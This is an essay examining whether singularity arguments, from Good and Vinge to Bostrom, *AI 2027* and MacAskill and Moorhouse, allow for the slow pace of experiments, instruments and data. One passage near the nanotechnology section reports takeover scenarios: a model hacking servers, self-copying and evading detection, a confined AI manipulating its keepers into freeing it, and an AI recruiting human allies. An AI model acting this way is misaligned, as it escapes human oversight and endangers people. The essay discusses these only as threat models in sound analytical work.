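# Do singularity arguments account for the practical constraints of experimental science?

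## What is the singularity, and what is the objection from experimental science?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes technical progress too fast for people to follow or predict. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in this sense in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress accelerating until human affairs could not continue as before.

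I. J. Good proposed the mechanism for the singularity in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes him as an early advocate of Bayesian statistics who had worked with Alan Turing on computer designs. Suppose someone builds a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine can design better machines than people can. Its successors can do the same, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last. The loop ends in a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

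Writers on the singularity have two kinds of superior intelligence in mind. The first is superior in speed. A mind that worked like a human one but ran a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about thirty seconds. The second is superior in quality, and would see things no human would see however long they had. The difference matters a good deal for science, because a faster thinker would wait as long as anyone else for a bacterial culture to grow, while a better one might need fewer cultures.

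Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the term "singularity", first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a widely read 1993 essay. He expected the transition to end the human era and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he stood by both dates in 2024. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, a boundary that an outsider has trouble seeing past. He does not mean that anything becomes infinite.

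These ideas are not fully consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends existing trends, while Good expects a sudden upswing and Vinge thinks nobody can forecast what comes afterwards. But all three expect superintelligence to advance technology very quickly, which is the claim that matters here. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year.

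### Experiment and observation

An experiment is a deliberate intervention in the world whose result someone measures, whereas observation means recording what happens without intervening. An astronomer who logs the positions of a comet is observing, while a biologist who starves one dish of cells, feeds another and counts the survivors is experimenting. The biologist learns something that watching cells in the wild might never reveal, because an intervention can separate causes that always occur together in nature and can create conditions that rarely arise on their own.

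A machine connected to the internet starts with an enormous stock of past observations and published experimental results, which it can think about without doing anything physical. To run a new experiment, it needs materials, equipment, a way to handle them, and time for the result to come in. New observations take fewer resources, but they also need equipment, since nobody saw a cell before there were microscopes.

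The objection from experiment is the claim that singularity arguments ignore or underrate all this: the experiments, the instruments and the data.

### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He starts with a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that argued for taking smarter-than-human AI seriously. In the scenario, a new AI absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a given chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains. Two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.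 Kelly instead imagines that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly thinks the mistake is "a confusion between intelligence and work". According to the institute's essay, even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties if they had a few centuries to think. Kelly thinks this remark inadvertently reveals an assumption that anyone can solve a problem by thinking about it hard enough. He calls this assumption thinkism.

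He is not quite fair to the scenario, which does include physical steps, with laboratories, a courier and a two-day wait. But the proteins fold, mix and assemble correctly on the first attempt, so nobody has to work out why a batch failed and order again. This is a more specific objection than "intelligence alone can't solve problems", and probably a stronger one.

Kelly then gives three examples. On ageing, he argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. On nuclear fusion, he argues that no AI could develop a working process within a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. (Kelly refers to fission experiments. Physicists also have decades of fusion experiments to read, but his point about the one-day timescale still holds.)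 On particle physics, he says that people have to build very large, complicated machines to learn what happens to subatomic particles, and that without a collider, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new".

He adds that experiments on living things take years, months, or at the very least days. The experimenter's intelligence doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect how fast a cell's metabolism runs.

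Kelly expects people to get around this by simulating the cell on a computer and speeding up the simulation. But he says somebody then has to check the simulation against real cells, which are no faster than before. A reader of Kelly's later republication of the essay objected that once a model contains a large part of reality, experimenting on the model is simply thinking. That seems right for whatever the model covers, but the reader conceded that it would not cover everything.

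Kelly sees nothing in physics or the human mind that rules out a machine as smart as people. He thinks a smarter one is probable, and very possible by 2045 or long before. He agrees that it would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. But he denies that discoveries would arrive within a year of its appearance, and he expects that something like immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

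Kelly tightened his argument in April 2017 in the online magazine Backchannel. He wrote that simulations can run faster than their subjects only because they leave something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He added that experiments produce contradictory data, which call for further experiments. This addition is important because it means some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He also applied the objection to Good's loop, arguing that building a better mind takes data, trial and error too, so an AI could not create a smarter successor by thinking alone.

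In the same essay he withdrew one of his earlier concessions, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. The objection from experiment doesn't depend on this dispute. If anything, the objection is more interesting when we assume a superintelligence exists and ask what it could do on its first day.

### The reply

The Singularity Institute answered Kelly four years later in an essay, *Think Twice*. A copy posted on 31 January 2013 has no byline, but the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* credits it to Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director. The essay therefore appeared no later than mid-December 2012. The newsletter also called Kelly's post one of the most substantive critiques of a fast AI takeoff by a prominent intellectual.

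Anissimov says outright that experiments are necessary. In his example, people can look at the surface of the Moon, but they have to experiment to learn what lies underneath or how metabolism works. He thinks the dispute is about how much a given mind can conclude from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

On data, he argues that humans have often had everything they needed for a discovery or invention and failed to combine it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the requirements for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells didn't appear until the modern era. His inoculation example is weaker because he dates the Indian text that describes it to the eighth century in one sentence and to about 750 BC in another, which changes the delay by some 1,500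 years.

The balloon supports his argument because the missing ingredient was the idea. The lenses support both his argument and the objection. A cleverer Roman might have invented the microscope, but he would still have had to build it and look through it before he knew about cells.

Anissimov also cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. He suggests that scientific breakthroughs may also need far less information than people suppose. That may be true, but the study is weak support for it because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. They needed the 168 bits only to pick him out from the faces they remembered, and could not have learned an unfamiliar face from so little information. Nobody has a complete set of theories of ageing from which to pick the right one with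 a few bits.

Anissimov lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. He describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once with 23 nanolitres of each compound, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. He also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, though he offers no evidence for the ratio.

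Most of this concerns the number of experiments. Running fifteen hundred tests side by side yields more data per day, but each test takes as long as before. Only running each experiment faster directly addresses Kelly's point about metabolism, and for this Anissimov proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Such a network is a model of a cell, so Kelly's demand that models be tested against the real thing applies to it too. Anissimov agrees that physical experiments will have to verify the models, but writes that a superintelligence can then use the verified ones at enormous speed.

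Anissimov's reply on ageing is stronger. Kelly had assumed that a cure requires a full account of how cells age. Anissimov replies that it might be enough to repair damage faster than it builds up, which could take much less knowledge. This is a good example of how a more intelligent researcher could need less data by choosing an easier problem. Researchers would still have to wait to find out whether the treated animals live longer.

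His historical case for acceleration is the Second World War, which he credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. Physical and biological processes were no faster in 1943 than in 1933, yet he roughly estimates that innovation ran at three to four times the earlier rate. For those technologies, it is fair to infer that the speed of natural processes was not what held research back before the war. But the first cause he lists is military spending, which pays for factories and test sites as well as for thinking.

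The weakest passage is about how the machine would experience time. Anissimov writes that a mind ten million times faster than a human one could experience as much time in about two hours as has passed since the founding of Rome, so human calendar time would mean little to it. But a one-day test would seem to such a mind to last some 27,000 years. It would have plenty of time to plan the next test, but it would still have to wait the full day for the result.

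He quotes the passage on colliders but does not answer it, and he does not discuss fusion. His advice to shrink experiments (he suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber rather than weights from the Tower of Pisa) helps little where the physics requires a huge machine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice* noticed this gap and named the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example of where intelligence helps least. The commenter wrote that there is no Moore's law for particle accelerators and that, as a civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts will hold back the rest.

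### Three claims in one objection

Kelly's examples sound alike, but they rest on different claims, and a reply to one can leave the others standing:

1. Some facts cannot be inferred from existing data, however good the reasoning. This is the claim behind his remarks on ageing and the scientific literature.
2. Experiments take time that thought cannot remove. This is the claim about metabolism and calendar time, and it depends both on how long each experiment lasts and on how many have to follow one another.
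3. Some instruments must exist before anyone can get the data at all. This is the collider.

Anissimov addresses the claim about inference and, at greater length, the claim about time. He barely addresses the claim about instruments, except to hope for better sensors and cheaper robots.

The complaint that singularity arguments "forget" experiments is also ambiguous. It may mean that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil left the subject out, which anyone can check by reading them. Or it may mean that the need for experiments makes their conclusion false, which reading cannot settle. An author who never mentions laboratories can still be right if a superintelligence needs few of them, and one who writes chapters about laboratories can still be wrong about how much they slow things down.

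Whether the conclusion is false also depends on how fast a singularity has to be. Kelly criticizes the instant version, in which cures and nanotechnology arrive in the first days. Anissimov describes the idea as indefinite lifespans and material abundance within years or even months. Both men accept that experiments are necessary and that a superintelligence would speed science up, but they disagree, mostly, about how much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since argued for something in between, with very fast progress that is still limited by slow physical steps. If science ran ten times faster than it does now, a century of work would fit into a decade. That would not require cells to divide any faster, and most people would still struggle to keep up with the changes.

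## Did the main authors on the singularity leave experiments out?

Some of the main authors left experiments out, but the later ones mostly didn't. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote earlier, said the least about laboratories. Since 2013, writers have openly discussed slow experiments in several of the best-known arguments for very fast progress, and two of those arguments include the delay in their forecasts. The omissions matter much more in some works than in others.

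### Arguments about design

In the passage that later writers quote from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) goes straight from designing a better machine to having one, leaving out the work of building and testing it. This gap is small if the better machine is a program, which can run as soon as someone has written it, but large if the machine needs new chips or a new factory. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which would have required a great deal of manufacturing in 1965.

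He thought that producing the first machine would take empirical research as well as reasoning. He writes that its designers need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he relies on a theory of how groups of brain cells hold memories and meanings. This research comes before the explosion, and the famous passage doesn't mention any afterwards. The passage also gives no timetable. If each generation took ten years to build, machines could still leave human intelligence "far behind", but few people would call that an explosion.

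Vinge (1993) explains the speed more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argues that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, while natural selection has to try them out in the world. He thinks a machine that ran these mental trials much faster would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals.

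This is close to what Kelly calls thinkism, since all the trials happen inside a mind. The comparison also weakens Vinge's argument to some extent. Humans could always imagine the results of their actions, but they still built laboratories because they often imagined them wrongly.

Vinge mentions experiments only in the work leading up to superintelligence. He expects the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation". He also proposes experiments on animal embryos, to see how a developing brain uses simulated neural structures, and expects no success in the first years. His account includes no such delays once the superintelligence exists, and he says we will be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Even when he imagines the singularity failing to happen, the reason is that computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work.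 A transition within days requires physical trials to be few or very quick. His looser forecast, that developments once expected in a million years will probably come within a century, leaves time for a great many trials.

Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He expects human-level AI within centuries, smarter-than-human AI within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades more. The last step depends on his "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% smarter than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10% smarter than the best its maker could design.

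He then lists what could go wrong:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each improvement may be smaller than the last.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that feeds on itself, such as programming, may not bring other abilities along with it.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may have the ability to build smarter systems and not use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

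Chalmers's list does not include experiments, instruments or data. He does name energy and money as resources that could run short, so a critic could add laboratory time to them. A critic could also use the correlation obstacle. Chalmers grants that programming ability might rise sharply without a similar rise in the ability to solve scientific problems, and the need for experiments would be a good reason to expect that.

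The omission costs him little, because he allows decades for each step and his conclusion is only that superintelligence will exist. It does more harm to a separate idea that he reports, the speed explosion. Suppose AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers objects that the laws of physics would stop this at some point. A more ordinary problem is that somebody has to make the chips. If making and testing each generation takes a fixed three months, the time for *n* generations in years is

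4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/4.

Ten generations then take about six and a half years, and the total time grows without limit as *n* does, so computer speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But computers would still double in speed about every three months from then on, or sixteenfold a year.

He overlooks physical work more plainly in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries. There he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. The project spent most of its money on plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. A fast enough mind might do the calculations in a second, but it could not enrich the uranium that quickly.

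### A trend and a formula

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues from trends, including trends in scientific instruments. Chalmers points out that Kurzweil bases his date for human-level AI on when people will be able to emulate a whole brain. This depends partly on measurement, because someone has to observe a brain in enough detail to copy it. Kurzweil therefore plots the resolution of brain scanners and the cost of reading DNA alongside the speed of computers, and extends all the curves into the future.

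A historical trend also includes the time spent on experiments, even if the author doesn't mention them. The fall in the cost of reading DNA, for example, already reflects the failed prototypes and weeks of waiting along the way. So Kurzweil did not leave experimental science out. But progress in building an instrument doesn't show how long it takes to learn something with it. Researchers can learn a lot about genes from cheap DNA sequencing, but it doesn't shorten a study of whether a treatment lets people live to 110. Kurzweil's forecasts about lifespan, unlike his forecasts about computing, depend on that kind of study.

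Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a formula instead:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies most of the optimisation power used to improve itself, each gain adds to the effort that goes into the next, and its intelligence grows exponentially.

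Experimental delays fit into the formula's denominator, recalcitrance. If a laboratory doubles its research effort but gets results no faster because everyone is waiting for the same test, recalcitrance has doubled by definition. The formula is therefore compatible with any amount of experimental delay and can't be used to predict how much to expect. Bostrom has to argue separately that recalcitrance will be low. He points to existing written knowledge and computers, which an AI could use without waiting for new ones. His view that a takeoff would probably be explosive depends on this assumption about data and equipment.

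Bostrom notes that the physical world would seem very slow to a fast mind, which might therefore prefer to work with digital objects or tiny, fast-moving manipulators. As Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains, Bostrom also describes a third kind of superintelligence, besides faster minds and better ones, in which a large group of lesser minds together outperform any existing one. Such a group would also have to wait for each result. Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to learn which actions work from as few observations as possible. By that definition, a more intelligent machine needs less data, but how much less is an open question.

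In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. Slow experiments would be one reason for growth to fall short of what Chalmers and Bostrom assume, but neither estimates the size of that effect.

### Authors who allow for the wait

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* addresses the worry that fast thinking "may prove useless without fast sensors and fast motor manipulators". Yudkowsky concedes that sensors and manipulators have improved more slowly than computers, and that if that continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands to carry out their experiments. He gives particle physics and astronomy as examples, and says that doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them "twice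 as frustrated about telescope time".

His first reply is that investment will shift. While human brains are the slow part of research, nobody has much reason to build faster instruments, but once thinking no longer limits research, people will invest in whatever does. As evidence that thinking is usually the slow part today, he observes that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, whereas physicists schedule every minute of an accelerator's time.

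This argument is clever, but it proves less than he wants. An empty laboratory shows that researchers could use the equipment for more hours, but their experiments may still depend on processes that run at their own pace, such as cultures growing in an incubator overnight.

Yudkowsky then objects to his own argument that, even with unlimited money, building new instruments takes far longer than rewriting a program. He compares this delay to the one that kept the first nuclear reactor under control. In Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, the figure would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because the growth depended on these delayed neutrons, the reaction's intensity doubled only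 every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the figure to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Waiting for sensors and manipulators might slow an intelligence explosion in the same way. The comparison is helpful partly because the delayed neutrons didn't stop the growth, but slowed it enough for people to shut the pile down.

His last reply is that a modern superintelligence would inherit scientific instruments, suppliers and huge stocks of data. One dropped into the thirteenth century with no knowledge of physics or chemistry might need a long time to make advanced tools. He pictures a whole civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, drawing every inference it can from what it receives, as in his earlier story "That Alien Message". He concludes that an AI would probably spend some time waiting for the physical world, but that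 the wait might not seem long to an outsider. This would require a short route from thinking to fast tools, and he suggests nanotechnology.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), counts the time experiments take when it estimates how much AI speeds up AI research. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The effect is measured by a progress multiplier, which is 1.5 if the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. This multiplier "includes the time it takes to run experiments". It is 1.5 in early 2026 of the story and about 3 in January 2027. It covers only progress from better algorithms, which *AI 2027* takes to be about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

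The allowance for experiments becomes large as the story goes on. OpenBrain runs about 200,000 copies of a later model, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. They treat experiments as an input alongside thought, noting that research teams with better judgement "still need to run experiments", although they choose better ones and learn more from them.

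But the experiments in question are mostly runs on computers, which don't require waiting for cells to grow. Physical work comes later in the scenario and happens quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. That leaves a year or two for an enormous amount of building, so the later part of the scenario requires a much stronger assumption about physical work than the earlier part.

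MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most explicit allowance for laboratories. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade if thinking were the only input. They note that this leaves out physical labour, equipment such as pilot plants, and experiments that have to be done in sequence or can't be sped up, such as drug trials. To cover these, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. Their cautious projection is that AI research effort will grow about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches total human research effort, though they give a cautious figure of ten billion in another passage. Both figures are far above the 10,000-fold requirement.

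The weak point is the factor of ten, which assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments at a fixed rate. Suppose a treatment needs twelve trials, each of which lasts a year and depends on the one before. More thinking, whether ten times as much or ten million times, helps only if it makes some of the trials unnecessary or shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that additional thinking would become "less and less useful" without more equipment. They answer that AI researchers could reuse old data, simulate more, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing the best possible experiments. These are reasons to expect fewer trials, but they don't show that ten is the right number.

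They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the number. Overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. The arithmetic may be correct, but it changes what the reader is likely to imagine. Their own list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops. A decade that produced a hundred years' worth of theorems and software would be extraordinary, but its achievements would look very different from those.

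### Nanotechnology at the first attempt

The nanotechnology scenario in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is the hardest case for anyone who thinks experiments are slow. Much as in the scenario that Kelly attacked, the AI learns to predict how molecules behave, and outside laboratories make the parts it designs. "Shortly afterward" it has its own nanotechnology, which it uses to build faster computers and other equipment. Yudkowsky offers this to illustrate one possible outcome, and warns that any such story adds many assumptions. But without some step of this kind, the AI has to wait for ordinary factories.

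The obvious objection is that new machinery rarely works the first time. Parts affect one another in ways the designer didn't consider, materials fall short of their specifications, and a small mistake in one place can ruin everything that depends on it. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't prevent these problems. Engineers had understood the physics of rockets for decades when SpaceX first launched its Falcon 1 rocket in 2006, but the first three launches failed. The causes were a fuel leak, sloshing propellant and a collision between two stages, none of which involved unknown physics. The problem is worse for molecular machinery, because its designers have no long record of earlier failures to learn from.

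However, "never" is too strong. Fermi correctly calculated that his pile would become able to sustain a reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The Manhattan Project used its uranium bomb in war without testing one first, because the design was simple enough for the physicists to trust. They did not trust the more complicated plutonium design, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert before using it. The same people, with the same knowledge of physics, needed a full trial for only one of the two designs.

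The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that the laws governing ordinary molecules are well known, so a better designer could predict more of what will happen. It could also look for the designs that are easiest to predict, and have many variants made at once, so that one success among a hundred failures would be enough. But in the wartime examples, the physicists could skip the last experiment because they had done earlier ones. Fermi's group had built a series of smaller piles to measure how neutrons behaved in them, and the bomb designers had years of measurements on uranium.

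Yudkowsky allows for failures and delays. In a footnote he describes an explosion that looks very fast to humans but consists of many parallel efforts, "most of which fail", with long waits for the results of distant experiments. The dispute is then about how many rounds of trial and error there are and how long each one lasts. If a round takes three days, ten rounds take a month and a hundred take about ten months. If a round takes a month, a hundred rounds take more than eight years. Nobody knows which case is most realistic, and "shortly afterward" fits only the one that takes a month in total. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question of how few trials a superintelligence would need.

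Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if thinking alone could solve the problem of predicting protein structures, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that predicting protein structures is a smaller part of developing the technology than his scenario implied. It is only partial evidence against his claim, though. Thinking alone did not solve the problem, since AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. AlphaFold also isn't the kind of system Yudkowsky was imagining, which was a superintelligence that would go on to do the rest of the work.

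A separate reply is that AI could be dangerous without any new science. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that one of its models might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, using only ordinary software. Vinge imagines a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers and gives them helpful advice, some of which incidentally sets it free. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the conquistador Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with an army made up mostly of local allies. An AI with human allies could likewise use the weapons and laboratories that people already have.

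This reply seems right, so doubts about nanotechnology aren't enough to dismiss the danger from AI. But it doesn't help the case for a singularity, because a machine that seized power with existing tools would still have to do its experiments afterwards.

| Work | Experiments | What a fast singularity needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ignored in the central passage | New machines that are quick to build, or gains from software alone |
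| Vinge (1993) | Mentioned, but only before superintelligence arrives | Mental trials that can replace most physical ones |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Instruments built in as trends | Biological knowledge that grows as fast as the instruments improve |
| Chalmers (2010) | Ignored in the list of obstacles | Little, since he allows decades for each step |
| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) | Built in and debated at length | A short route from thinking to fast tools |
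| Bostrom (2014) | Mentioned, with room in the formula | Low recalcitrance |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Built in for AI research | Very fast physical construction after early 2028 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Built in as a tenfold allowance | Thinking that can make up for scarce experiments, or enough progress in fields that need few |

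## How much could a superintelligence infer from data that already exist?

Kelly's complaint that the literature on ageing doesn't contain enough of the right data would apply even to a machine that thought infinitely fast. How much a perfect reasoner could infer from a fixed set of data is partly a mathematical question, and two ideas from probability theory help answer it.

Bayesian updating means revising the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data. For two rival hypotheses the rule is

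posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how much more likely one hypothesis seemed than the other before the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Suppose a coin is either ordinary or two-headed, and ordinary seems 100 times as likely. A two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time, so each head halves the odds in favour of the ordinary coin. After seven heads in a row, the odds have fallen from 100 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, and the two-headed coin is slightly more likely.

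Now suppose someone reads the date on the coin. This is new information, but if both kinds of coin are equally likely to carry that date, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Much of the argument about superintelligence is about how much of the world's data is equally useless for telling competing hypotheses apart.

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, supplies prior odds for every computable hypothesis at once. It treats each computer program that could generate the data as a hypothesis and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. As data arrive, the method discards every program that would have produced something else and predicts the future from those that remain. It is a precise version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. It gives a ceiling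 to compare real reasoners with, although no computer can carry it out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer.

### The webcam and the apple

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues that people are nowhere near this ceiling. Most of the piece is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about seven weeks they deliver 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid, a sort of picture, and another grid arrives every ten years. After a few grids, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders are slow and not very intelligent, and people eventually outwit them. In the analogy, the senders stand for us and the people in the story stand for a superintelligence.

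Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. People have argued ever since about his next claim, that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. The third frame matters because two positions give only a speed, and a third is needed to show that the speed is changing. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

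Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. Also, one more bit can't remove more than half of the remaining probability on average. If hypotheses with 10% of the probability predict that the next bit will be a 1, and the rest predict a 0, then a 1 would remove 90% of the probability, but there is only a 10% chance of seeing it, and a 0 would remove just 10%. The expected removal is 18%, and it reaches its maximum of 50% when the hypotheses are evenly split. Yudkowsky thinks these limits are too high to be reassuring, and points out that the power of a supernova is limited too.

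The story's events support pure thought less than its moral does. After ten years with the first grid, people still have two leading theories. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Most of the planet had spent that decade thinking without settling the question, yet the second grid rules out the leading automaton theories within 128 bits, or about two minutes of data. The third grid forces a major revision of the surviving theory. The story is only fiction, but even in it people later rely on the aliens' experimental work, learning a great deal from their physics papers and getting their laboratories to make molecules.

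### Having the idea and knowing that it is true

The computational physicist who writes as titotal analyzed the apple claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its hypotheses after three frames, and would give relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal mentions the weaker reading, in which the machine only invents the equations, and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too.

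The two of them are partly talking about different achievements. Thinking of relativity takes almost no data. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it, and a mind that explored enough mathematics might well write down Einstein's equations as one possibility among millions. But telling that relativity is true requires data that would have come out differently if the theory were false.

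For an apple near the ground, the data would hardly differ. At a distance *R* from the centre of a mass *M*, relativity's correction to Newton's theory is roughly

*GM* / *Rc*²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. With the Earth's mass and radius this comes to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a bit less than one part in a billion. If a webcam takes 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. The two theories disagree about its position by some 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a fraction of the width of an atom. Suppose, generously, that the camera can place the apple to within a tenth of a millimetre. Then the likelihood ratio will usually lie between 0.9999998 and 1.0000002. Someone who started out thinking Newton's theory 1,000 times as likely would still think so at the end.

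Even this overstates the evidence. The observer doesn't know the Earth's mass and has to estimate the strength of gravity from the fall itself, so a Newtonian can explain the tiny difference by supposing that the Earth is slightly heavier. More video of the same kind can't rule out that explanation, however well anyone averages away the errors.

titotal doubts that the machine would get as far as Newton. The apple speeds up at a constant rate, but perhaps the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, since the pull between them is far too weak for a camera to detect. To explain the fall by masses attracting one another, the machine has to suppose that there is something out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. It also has no evidence about how gravity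 changes with distance. A defender could say that the inverse-square law is a natural guess in three-dimensional space, where an influence that spreads out evenly gets weaker with the square of the distance. That is a good reason to think of Newton's law, but the video doesn't test it.

### Millions of bits, but about what?

A simple way to approach this question is to count bits. Yudkowsky says that the physics of our universe isn't very complicated in absolute terms, and titotal agrees that its laws are short when written down. Suppose they fit into a program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. If each bit of data ruled out half of the remaining hypotheses, 8,000 bits would be enough to pick out one program from all those of that length. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 22 million bits, more than 2,700 times as many.

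But hardly any of these bits are about gravity. Most repeat their neighbours, since a pixel in the middle of a red apple is nearly always next to another red one. The rest describe this particular apple's bruises, the position of the lamp and the quirks of the sensor, and a perfect reasoner could learn a lot about those things. But Newton's theory and Einstein's give practically the same probability to a bruise on the left side, so the bruise, like the date on the coin, is practically no help in choosing between them. Yudkowsky's own point about zero correlation covers this, and titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on. Similarly, once twenty frames have shown a constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little.

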